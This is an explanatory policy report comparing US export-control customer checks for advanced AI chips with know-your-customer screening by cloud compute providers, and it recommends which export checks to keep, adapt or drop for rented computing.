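# Customer Screening in Export Licensing and in Cloud Computing Contracts

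## How an export licence and a cloud contract each check a customer

Customer screening means finding out who a buyer is, where the goods or services will go and what the buyer will do with them, so that a seller or a government can turn the wrong buyer away. Exporters of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, screen customers under government rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, they have covered the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models.

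A company that needs such computing power can rent it from a compute provider, which owns or operates the chips, instead of buying chips itself. The usual product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw computing capacity on which the customer runs its own software. The customer has remote access, meaning that it uses the chips over a network without possessing them.

When chips are sold abroad, nearly all the checking happens before they leave the country, because the buyer holds them afterwards. A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out, so it can keep checking the customer for as long as the contract runs.

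### The sale of a chip

An exporter who follows BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

An exporter classifies an item by finding it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. In the October 2023 version, which Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) summarises, a chip falls in the upper tier if its total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of computing power, is at least 4800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1600 also falls in that tier if its performance density, roughly TPP for a given area of chip, is at least 5.92.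 BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS to do it. A mistaken classification does not excuse an exporter who needed a licence and shipped without one.

The exporter next checks the destination. Most entries on the list give a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter looks up that reason against the destination country on a chart. A mark in the cell means the exporter needs a licence, unless one of the standing exceptions in the EAR applies. Some entries name their destinations directly. For AI chips, the important group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip controls also cover companies elsewhere if their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau.

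The exporter then screens the end user, who will finally use the item, and the end use, which is what that user will do with it. These checks apply to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods with no entry of their own on the control list. As part of this screening, BIS encourages exporters to check customers' names against the Consolidated Screening List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*. That list includes the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence.

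The rest of the check is a judgement about what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge means actual knowledge of a fact or awareness of a high probability that it is true. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says until a warning sign, or red flag, appears. The exporter must then resolve the red flag before going ahead. One listed example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

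An exporter applies for a licence when it needs one and no exception fits. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a stated use. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives BIS nine days for initial processing, in which it can approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review it, and an agency that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The government has 90 calendar days to resolve the application or refer it to the President. The timetable can pause for a pre-licence check, in which US officials establish the recipient's identity and reliability. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

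The licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application. For physical goods it caps quantity and dollar value, and it normally lasts four years. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. Whether BIS grants a licence also depends on its current policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

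When goods ship, the exporter files the export details electronically with the government, puts a destination control statement on the invoice and shipping documents, and keeps its records for five years. BIS can still stop the goods at this stage, and can order a carrier to return or unload a shipment already on its way. It loses this physical control once the buyer takes delivery. The case for screening cloud customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) centres on the fact that an exported chip cannot be called back.

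### The rental of computing power

No comparable rulebook sets the order of customer checks in a cloud contract. BIS long held that providing computing capacity is a service, and that a provider who ships nothing to the customer exports nothing. An alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes this advice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in 2023 that exporters' due-diligence duties therefore did not apply to cloud services, and that providers did not even have to collect their customers' location. BIS changed its position for some large rentals in its interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026. The sequence below is mostly commercial habit, and individual providers depart from it.

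How a cloud provider checks a customer depends largely on the form of rental. An on-demand customer starts and stops machines at will and pays for the time used. A customer who reserves capacity commits to a quantity for a fixed term in return for assured supply and, usually, a lower price. A customer can also rent whole machines, often called "bare metal", and run its own operating system on them with little or no provider software in between. In resale, another company buys capacity and rents it out, so the provider's contract is with the reseller and the provider may not know the end user. These forms can be combined, as when a reseller reserves whole machines for a year and rents them to its own customers by the hour.

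The customer opens an account by giving a name and contact details and accepting the provider's terms. The provider then checks the customer's identity and payment details. For a small account these can be almost the same check, since the provider's main commercial concern is getting paid. A valid payment card shows that somebody will pay, but it is little evidence of who will use the chips, and less of who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

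Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which began in banking, establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. As of October 2023, US cloud providers had no general duty to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI computing (Egan and Heim, 2023). Providers still looked more closely at large customers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS in December 2023, Heim and Egan reported that anyone wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider because chips were scarce. They added that an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars usually brings more extensive due diligence.

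In cloud computing, the closest equivalent to delivering exported goods is allocation, when the provider assigns chips in a data centre to the customer and opens the connection. For a large customer, the provider may design and build a cluster to order. An AI chip usually serves one customer at a time, which makes it easier to tell which customer is using it.

From then on the provider measures use in chip-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour, and bills on that count. Chip-hours interest regulators because they can be converted into computing work. One example is a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the customer achieves 40 per cent of that rate, one chip-hour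 yields 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, and the run needs some 69 million chip-hours. Completing it in 60 days would take about 48,000 chips. At $5 a chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $350 million. Heim and Egan give the same figures for chips and cost, and conclude that a provider would probably notice a customer of this size.

The provider knows the hours exactly, but the 40 per cent used in the conversion is an assumption. The provider also cannot tell from the total whether the customer used those hours on one large model or on a hundred small jobs, so the bill gives only an upper limit on what the customer can have done.

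An on-demand rental runs until someone stops it, so it may never come up for renewal. Reserved capacity has an end date, and negotiating a new term is a natural occasion for re-verification, which means repeating a customer's checks during the relationship. A rental ends when the term lapses, when the customer closes the account, or when the provider cuts the customer off for non-payment or breach of terms. The chips stay in place for the next customer, but the departing customer can keep anything it made with them, such as a trained model.

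### Heim and Egan's comparison

Heim and Egan's comment of December 2023 sets the two kinds of control against each other on four points. The cells below paraphrase theirs.

| Point of control | Physical chips | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|
| Country: which countries can reach the technology | Yes for the first destination; no direct control over redistribution | Yes, through geographic or jurisdictional limits, given sufficient checks on end users |
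| End user: who is using it | Limited to the initial sale; no oversight of later transfers | Possible, through continuing identity checks under a KYC scheme, with access restricted for customers who fail |
| End use: how they are using it | None at this stage | Possible; the volume of use can indicate the scale and potential risk of a project |
| Ability to adjust control later | None at this stage | High; providers can restrict or halt access as circumstances change |

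This is a policy argument. BIS had asked the public how it should deal with access to controlled chips through the cloud, and Heim and Egan answered that it should require KYC checks above a high threshold of computing use and bar parties on the Entity List from that level of service. They opposed a blanket ban on customers from China and other embargoed countries. The table supports that advice, but its "yes", "limited" and "possible" entries are the two researchers' judgements and aren't based on a count of diverted chips or a trial of a provider's checks.

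The columns are also not quite comparable, because the one for chips describes export controls as they stood in 2023, while the one for rented computing partly describes a KYC scheme that Heim and Egan were asking the government to create. Chip controls might look better too if all their proposed improvements were included. According to a footnote to the table, mechanisms built into the chips could one day enforce limits on how they are used and by whom.

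The case for the cloud is stronger in some rows than in others. It is strongest in the fourth row, because a provider that operates the chips can switch off access regardless of what else it knows about the customer. In the end-user and country rows, it depends on the evidence the provider collects. Continuing checks on end users are only as good as that evidence, and a provider cannot exclude customers from a country if it does not know where they come from or who owns them. The case is weakest in the end-use row. An export official asks about end use to learn what an item is for, such as a weapons programme or a weather service, while the volume of computing shows how big the project is. Size is enough for Heim and Egan's purpose, because they are concerned with the largest AI models and it is a fair sign of those, but it would not be enough for a rule against a particular military use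 that needs only modest computing power.

### Duties after delivery, and blind spots in the cloud

The table's "none" for exported chips is accurate for physical control but too strong as a statement of law, because licence conditions can bind the foreign recipient after the goods arrive. A transfer (in-country), which in the EAR means a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, can need separate permission. BIS can also include conditions on cloud access in a chip licence, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes. It did something similar in January 2026, when terms published in the Federal Register for certain chips bound for China required the recipient to run rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Under the remote-access rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation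 if the use of their computing capacity changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

One chip can go through both sets of checks. A data-centre company abroad is screened as a customer when it buys the chip under export rules, then screens its own customers when it rents the chip out.

After delivery, export law mainly lacks a way to see who is using the goods and how. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the chip controls presuppose an ability to verify end use and end user after the sale, but don't provide it. A duty still has some value when nobody can observe compliance, since BIS can punish a breach that comes to light, but it doesn't give BIS control over how the chips are used.

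Compute providers also can't see everything their customers do. Some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's activity at the system level. A customer that rents whole machines may run no software that reports back to the provider, and a reseller's customers may appear on the provider's books as a single account. Providers can ask customers to state their purpose, but Heim and Egan acknowledge that such statements are hard to verify in practice. A provider in this position can still count chip-hours and cut off the connection, but it has little idea what the customer is using the chips for.

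### What each check depends on

In export practice, classification, destination checks, list screening and the licence decision must happen at some event before delivery, while the seller can still withhold something. They do not depend on the seller keeping the goods. Computing rental has similar events, such as opening an account, allocating chips and renewing a reservation. The export checks can be applied at any of these, provided the rule specifies which. Choosing the event is harder for on-demand customers, who may start and stop machines many times a day, because a full review at every start would be impractical.

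Metering offers a way round this, because a rule can require a check when a customer's use reaches a set level. Heim and Egan suggest warnings when accumulated use reaches, say, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold, and KYC checks at the threshold itself, with access ending for a customer who has not passed them. That scheme does depend on the provider's continuing possession of the hardware, as does any other check that counts use or stops a customer whose circumstances have changed. Re-verification depends on it only in part. An exporter can also question an old buyer again, but if the answers are bad it can only refuse the next order and report what it has learned to BIS.

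## Export checks made before delivery, and which of them work for rented computing

Before shipping goods, an exporter decides who may have them, so each of its checks relies on facts that are true on the day of shipment. When computing is rented, some of those facts do not exist and others change during the contract.

### Item classification

Classification sorts goods by what they can do. It assumes the risk goes with the object, because whoever holds a chip can use its full performance for as long as it works. Heim and Egan think a Chinese organisation's use of a few powerful chips would matter little by itself. But chips exported in small lots can be combined inside the country, which is one reason chip controls are blunt.

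A customer cannot stockpile rented chips and can use only the number the provider assigns, for the hours it pays for. The chips' control-list entry is the same whether a customer rents one Nvidia H100 for an afternoon or 20,000 for three months, so the entry is little help in judging how much a rental matters. The rental itself has no entry, because the provider hands over no item.

Providers still need the classification to know which of their machines count towards a threshold, such as the one in the remote-access rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and aggregate TPP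 is the sum over all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750.

Adding up the performance of only the controlled chips leaves out weaker ones. CSET warned in 2023 that Chinese organisations might reach similar total performance by buying or renting chips that the controls do not cover. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 1600 falls below the upper tier of the control-list entry, and about 7,500 such chips add up to a TPP of 12 million. In practice they would do less work than fewer, stronger chips with the same total, because chips lose time exchanging data with one another. A rental rule could include these chips by counting every AI chip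 a customer uses, whatever its classification, since the provider already bills for all of them.

### Destination

A crate is shipped to one country, which the exporter looks up on a chart. Rented computing can involve several countries. For example, a company headquartered in Shenzhen could own a Singapore subsidiary that rents chips in Malaysia, with engineers logging in from Shenzhen and Dubai. The chips would stay in Malaysia, but the contract would point to Singapore and the network records to China and the United Arab Emirates. The chart doesn't specify which of these countries to look up.

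In 2023 CSET showed that a customer and the chips it used could be in different countries. A Chinese company could buy controlled chips for its data centre in Virginia, and a user in China could rent controlled chips in another country, because neither transaction involved an export. Providers did not have to record which chips a customer could access, so even a willing provider might have lacked the information to apply a rule based on location.

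BIS partly addressed this in its chip controls, which depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS did this to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries. The headquarters test suits rented computing well because a customer's headquarters stays the same wherever its engineers log in. But the provider must find out who owns the customer, which is harder than reading an address.

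The data centre's country still matters. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the remote-access rule requires a licence to send advanced chips there, with an exception for certain US-related recipients. A rental rule therefore needs two facts instead of a single destination. The first is where the hardware is, which the government can establish when the data centre buys it. The second is where the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are.

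A customer's login location is weaker evidence. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) that a foreign customer with enough money for a frontier training run can also afford false identification, shell companies and disguised network addresses. A login from the expected country therefore proves very little, though one from an unexpected country gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

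### Licensed quantity and value

A licence for goods limits how much an exporter can ship. Each shipment reduces the amount left, and the exporter stops at zero. The count is useful because it shows how much the recipient has received, such as 500 chips.

Rented use goes up and down. A customer may run 200 chips in March, 3,000 for two weeks in April and none in May, and no single figure on a licence describes that. A regulator could limit either the number of chips in use at one time or the chip-hours used over a period, but the two limits catch different customers:

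| Customer | Chips in use | Time | Chip-hours | Limit of 750 chips at once | Limit of 2 million chip-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | One year | 6.1 million | Within it | Over it |
| B | 7,000 | Ten days | 1.7 million | Over it | Within it |

Customer A gets more than three times as much computing as customer B, but only B exceeds the limit on chips. Limiting chips slows a customer down, which gives the provider more time to notice a problem, while limiting chip-hours restricts the size of the whole job. A rule about training large models needs a limit on chip-hours and would benefit from having both.

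The 12 million TPP threshold limits chips, since TPP measures a rate. A customer that ran 750 H100s all year at 40 per cent of their top speed would stay under the threshold and complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 at which the 2023 US executive order required reports.

A dollar cap works even worse, because the price of a chip-hour varies with the length of the commitment and market conditions. If the price fell from $5 to $2.50, a fixed cap would allow twice as much computing. The value of an order can still be a reason to look more closely at the customer, but it should not determine what the customer may use.

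### The end-user statement

An end-user statement is the buyer's written declaration of who will use the goods and for what purpose. The exporter relies on that purpose staying the same after the statement is signed. This is reasonable for a machine tool in a factory, which does much the same job for years.

The same cluster of AI chips can train a translation model one week and a model that picks out targets in drone footage the next. Even a customer's honest statement of intended use can go out of date within weeks, when a start-up changes its product or a contractor takes on a new client.

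The remote-access rule exempts computing that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, as long as somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule requires that these systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes systems that generate new content. A report filed at the start cannot show exclusive use over the following year, because the operator could put a text-generating model on the same chips a month later.

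The statement may also have to cover the customer's own clients. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts computing as provided "for" a D:5 company if a customer from elsewhere trains models on that company's behalf. The answer from a developer that builds models to order could therefore change with each new client.

Governments seldom test these declarations on site, even for goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 54 pre-licence checks, or roughly one for every 565 applications. Reviewers can compare a statement with other records and with intelligence, but they mostly work from documents.

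For a rental, the statement is more useful with figures and an expiry date. The customer would say how many chips it expects to use, for how long, for what kind of work and on whose behalf, and would promise to report changes. The provider could then compare the forecast with the bill. Fist points out that providers can already infer a good deal from hardware configuration and chip-hours, since a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not hosting a blog. If a customer forecast 100 chips for running a finished model and now uses 5,000 linked together, the provider could ask about the difference, though it still could not tell a civilian model from a military one of the same size.

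### Party lists, and a list that changes during the contract

Name screening works almost the same way for rentals as for exports, because comparing a name with a list doesn't depend on shipping goods. In both cases, its main weakness is that it checks only the name the customer gives. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the names on the orders hid the real buyers. A company set up for that purpose can rent chips as easily as it can buy servers, so list screening also depends on ownership checks.

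The difference is bigger when the list changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 entities to the Entity List in 2025. When BIS adds a buyer, an exporter holds back the next shipment but cannot take back goods it has already delivered. BIS often makes an exception for goods in transit. Under the remote-access rule, for example, shipments already en route on publication could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale.

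A cloud provider has no shipment to hold back when a customer is added to the list. A customer accepted on Monday may be on the list by Friday, with 2,000 chips already running. To discover this, the provider has to screen its existing customers again after every change to the list. Software can do most of that work, and the main burden is the staff time spent checking innocent customers with similar names.

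The rule must then say how long the service may continue. BIS has suggested generous periods. A January 2024 proposal described by Fist would have let the government order US providers to restrict foreign customers involved in malicious cyber activity, and would have given the providers 180 days to comply. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 60 days on 48,000 H100s, so a customer could complete three in 180 days. The remote-access rule requires data centres that already provide "significant" computing to the companies it covers to obtain a licence within 90 days, which is long enough for one such run.

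A provider also cannot count on getting a licence to keep serving a customer that BIS has added to the Entity List. BIS reports that it granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, and only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

A customer's status can also change when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds no names to its lists. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed companies to businesses that they own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If a rental rule had adopted these restrictions, a provider serving a listed company's half-owned subsidiary would have had to stop service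 for six weeks and then resume it until January 2027, when it would have to stop again if BIS let the suspension lapse. An exporter would face the same changes, but only when the customer placed an order. A rental rule that uses an export list should therefore set its own start date and a wind-down period for customers already receiving service.

### What the seller knows, and when

A seller's duties under export rules depend on what it knew at the time of the transaction. For a sale of goods, that time is usually easy to identify. A computing provider, however, supplies its service every hour and keeps learning about the customer, so what it learns in the sixth week should count when it supplies computing in the seventh. A rental rule can keep the EAR definition of knowledge but must apply it throughout the contract.

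The knowledge standard also needs a duty to collect information. CSET argued in 2023 that a new control on cloud services would make a provider liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known it was serving China. Providers did not have to ask where their customers were, so those that asked the least would have had the lowest risk of liability.

The remote-access rule requires chip sellers to obtain information about a foreign data centre's own customer checks, including who owns its customers. Lawyers describe the effect of missing information differently. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say the rule presumes the exporter has knowledge if the data centre cannot or will not answer. On that reading, the lack of an answer is enough to trigger the licence requirement. National Law Review calls the missing information a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding,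 in which case other evidence might clear up the doubt. Anyone who copies this provision into a rental rule should state which effect they intend.

Red flags also work well for rented computing, because they depend on a mismatch between the customer and the order. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. In computing, a newly formed company with no technical staff might ask for 2,000 networked chips. A customer might also pay through an unrelated company in another country, or keep its use just under a threshold month after month. There may be innocent explanations, and the provider's job is to ask for one and record the answer.

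Under export guidance, a seller should resolve a red flag before going ahead, and an exporter can keep the goods in the warehouse while it asks. This leaves a gap for rented computing, where a doubt may arise after the provider has started supplying the service. The rule has to specify whether service continues during the enquiry, and for how long. A sensible starting point is to refuse any increase in capacity immediately and allow a short, fixed time for an explanation before restricting what the customer already has.

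### Case-by-case review and an account opened in minutes

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025 and 60 days in 2024, according to its annual report. The average in fiscal year 2023 was 38 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association found a higher average of 76 days for chip exports to allied countries in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

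Two surveys of exporters found even longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology firms between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those that answered the question on review times, 56 per cent put their average at more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent put it within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for firms that named China as a main market and 135 for the others, although there were only seven firms in the second group. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, Zheng (2026) surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council in July. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years.

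These results can be consistent with the official average. The BIS figure covers all kinds of goods and is based on applications processed during the year, so it may leave out those still pending. The surveys are small and overrepresent firms with a grievance. CSIS acknowledges this about its own sample, which it recruited through industry associations and which consists mainly of large semiconductor companies. A rule-maker can reasonably plan on about two months for an ordinary application and six months or more for a sensitive one involving advanced chips and China.

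Part of the delay may be temporary. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that current and former BIS employees blame the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, for insisting on screening every application himself. A person familiar with the agency's operations told Bloomberg that tighter control had not caused a backlog, and pointed to the 43-day government shutdown in 2025. But even the 2023 average of 38 days would be far too slow for most rentals.

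An on-demand customer can open an account and start a machine in minutes, though a provider may hold back its scarcest chips from new accounts. The average licence takes 62 days, which is about 9,000 times as long as a ten-minute setup and slightly longer than the 60-day training run on 48,000 chips. The number of rentals is also a problem, because a rule that sent 30,000 a year to BIS would roughly double its caseload.

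The mismatch is much smaller for a large reserved cluster, because a government review could run alongside the contract negotiations and any building work. The review could also be simpler than a full licence application. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes a lighter procedure that BIS used for certain chips not meant for data centres. The exporter notified BIS and waited 25 days for confirmation that it could ship without an ordinary licence. A provider could send a similar notice when it begins negotiating a large reservation.

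For everyone else, the provider has to make the decision itself under rules set in advance. The government can then review the provider's procedure and a sample of its decisions, which takes far fewer officials than reviewing each customer.

### Why some checks should still come first

Delaying a customer at the start may seem unnecessary if the provider can end access at any time. Heim and Egan used this flexibility to argue against a blanket ban on customers from embargoed countries. They wrote that the government could impose restrictions quickly if a serious risk appeared, and that customer checks would reveal whether anyone from a country of concern was contracting for record amounts of computing.

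That reasoning works when the harm requires continued use of the chips, as when somebody runs a harmful service on them, but not when the harm lies in a result the customer can take away. A finished training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which the developer can copy to its own storage and keep after the provider ends the contract. Developers also save copies during training, so a customer cut off on day 45 of a 60-day run may keep three-quarters of the work and continue on other chips.

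Export law offers little help in controlling what customers take out of rented computing systems. The remote-access rule removed the control on exporting certain model weights that was part of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

How much work a provider can prevent by cutting off a customer depends on how quickly the job finishes. If a job needs W operations, the customer has N chips and each chip completes r operations an hour, the job takes W ÷ (N × r) hours. On H100s that each complete about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, as in the earlier example, a job of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold, would take about 39 days with 750 chips and less than six with 5,000. A provider that reviewed the account after 30 days could stop about the last fifth of the 750-chip job, but the 5,000-chip job would have finished more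 than three weeks earlier.

The same formula gives the customer size above which a prior check is most needed. If the provider reviews accounts every 30 days, any customer with more than about 965 H100s can complete a job of 10^24 operations between two reviews. With weekly reviews, the threshold rises to about 4,100, so more frequent monitoring reduces the number of customers who have to wait for a check before they start. The job size is only illustrative, and a rule-maker worried about smaller jobs would get lower thresholds.

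A check before delivery tests a customer's identity and stated intentions, both of which a rich customer can fake, and it cannot detect a later change of plan. It also drives away some customers. Heim and Egan warn that strict US rules could send customers to providers in less regulated countries, where the US government would see less of what they do. These are good reasons not to make every small customer wait, but they matter less for a large allocation of computing, where the customer expects to negotiate and a mistake may be impossible to correct.

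### Keep, adapt or drop

| Export check | Decision | Form it should take for rented computing |
|---|---|---|
| Item classification | Adapt | Use it to identify hardware, and set the threshold on the total performance a customer receives |
| Country of the data centre | Keep | Check it when the data centre acquires the chips |
| Country of delivery as a test of the customer | Drop | Use the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent instead |
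| Licensed quantity | Adapt | Limit chips in use at one time and chip-hours over a fixed period |
| Licensed dollar value | Drop | Treat a large order as a reason for closer checks |
| End-user statement | Adapt | Ask for expected use in figures, add an expiry date and require notice of changes |
| Party lists | Keep | Screen before access and after every list change, with a set wind-down period |
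| Red flags | Keep | Hold any increase in capacity during the enquiry, and set a deadline for an answer |
| Knowledge at the time of the transaction | Adapt | Apply the standard throughout the contract, with a duty to collect basic facts |
| Case-by-case government review | Adapt | Reserve it for the largest allocations, and let providers decide the rest under published rules |
| Completing checks before supply | Adapt | Require full checks first if the customer could finish a harmful job before the next review |

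## Export controls that continue after delivery

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centres that export controls can apply throughout a chip's life, including its import, use, transfer, storage and disposal. The controls are harder to enforce after delivery because BIS has to find out what happened to goods that someone else holds.

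### Conditions, records and revocation

A licence condition that continues after delivery might require the buyer to keep the chips at a named address or to admit US officials. The exporter holds the licence, so it has to tell the buyer which conditions apply. When the licence expires, the exporter can no longer ship chips under it, but those already delivered remain subject to the EAR, including its rules on in-country transfers.

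BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The effect depends on how much of the order has been delivered. If a company has received 2,000 of the 10,000 chips it ordered, revocation blocks the other 8,000. Once all 10,000 have arrived, the company keeps them, though it may have trouble getting repairs, spare parts and newer models.

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. If a distributor in Malaysia sends servers to China without the required licence, a repair firm that later works on them knowing this commits its own violation. Awareness that a violation is highly probable also counts as knowledge. The prohibition therefore applies to people who handle the goods later, even if no licence named them, but it deters only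 those who trade with the United States or have some other reason to fear US penalties.

Exporters must keep their records for five years, and a known re-export or diversion restarts that period. Investigators can use these records to trace chips to the first buyer, but not to find out where the chips are now.

### Visits after shipment

BIS can check what happened to exported goods through a post-shipment verification, in which US officials visit the foreign company that received them. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make these visits to confirm that the recipient has used or passed on the items lawfully and has kept to any licence conditions. They can visit even if the goods needed no licence. The embassy, or in some countries the host government, first writes to the company and identifies the transactions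 being checked.

The officers rely on the company and the host government to let them in, and BIS's main leverage is its power to restrict future trade. If officers can't complete a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions for shipments to that company, and they need a written statement for shipments to it. Since October 2022, if the host government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A company that already has all the chips it wants may be willing to accept either listing.

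Only 11 officers were stationed abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a bill in Congress, reproduced by congress.wiki. The same findings list more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, counting visits before and after shipment. That would be about 127 checks a year for each officer, or one every two working days, and many officers cover several countries. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in June that post-shipment visits in China and Hong Kong covered less than 1 per cent of the items exported there each year (Commerce OIG, 2026).

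That share would matter less if officers chose the items at random. Suppose a data centre received 10,000 chips and 1 per cent of them have disappeared. An officer who asks to see 300 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. The result is nearly the same for 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that the officer can reach every rack and that the company has not used its advance notice to bring the missing chips back for the day.

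The number of sites is a better guide to the workload of checking chips after delivery than the number of chips. According to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If each data centre held 50,000 chips, they would fill about 18 data centres, which a few officers could visit every year. If each held 760, roughly the number of H100s that reaches the threshold in the remote-access rule, they would fill nearly 1,160. Visiting each of those once would take more than four-fifths as many checks as were made worldwide in 2024.

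A visit also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. In a May 2026 audit, Commerce OIG (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and that officials had not submitted evidence from inspections to supervisors for review. BIS did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check, or complete enforcement action when officers could not verify a recipient.

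Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the whole agency had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. It also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

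More officers could count more servers, but that wouldn't show who is using them. To find out, an officer would need to obtain and understand the data centre's customer accounts and usage logs. Even complete logs would not cover customers who arrive the following week.

### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

Approving a recipient in advance gives BIS a different kind of leverage, because the recipient can lose its approved status. BIS created the Validated End-User (VEU) programme in 2007 to let exporters ship certain goods to approved foreign companies without a separate licence each time. A committee with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, among others, decided which companies qualified. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres.

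The approval covered particular sites. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explains that a shipment had to match the approved entry, including the eligible items and the data centre's name and address. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations. The scheme excluded countries under a US arms embargo.

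The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants to the Validated End-User (VEU) programme might have to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) detailed information about their customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. The guidelines also called for a credible plan or a proven record on physical, cyber and personnel security. Once approved, companies had to report to BIS and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

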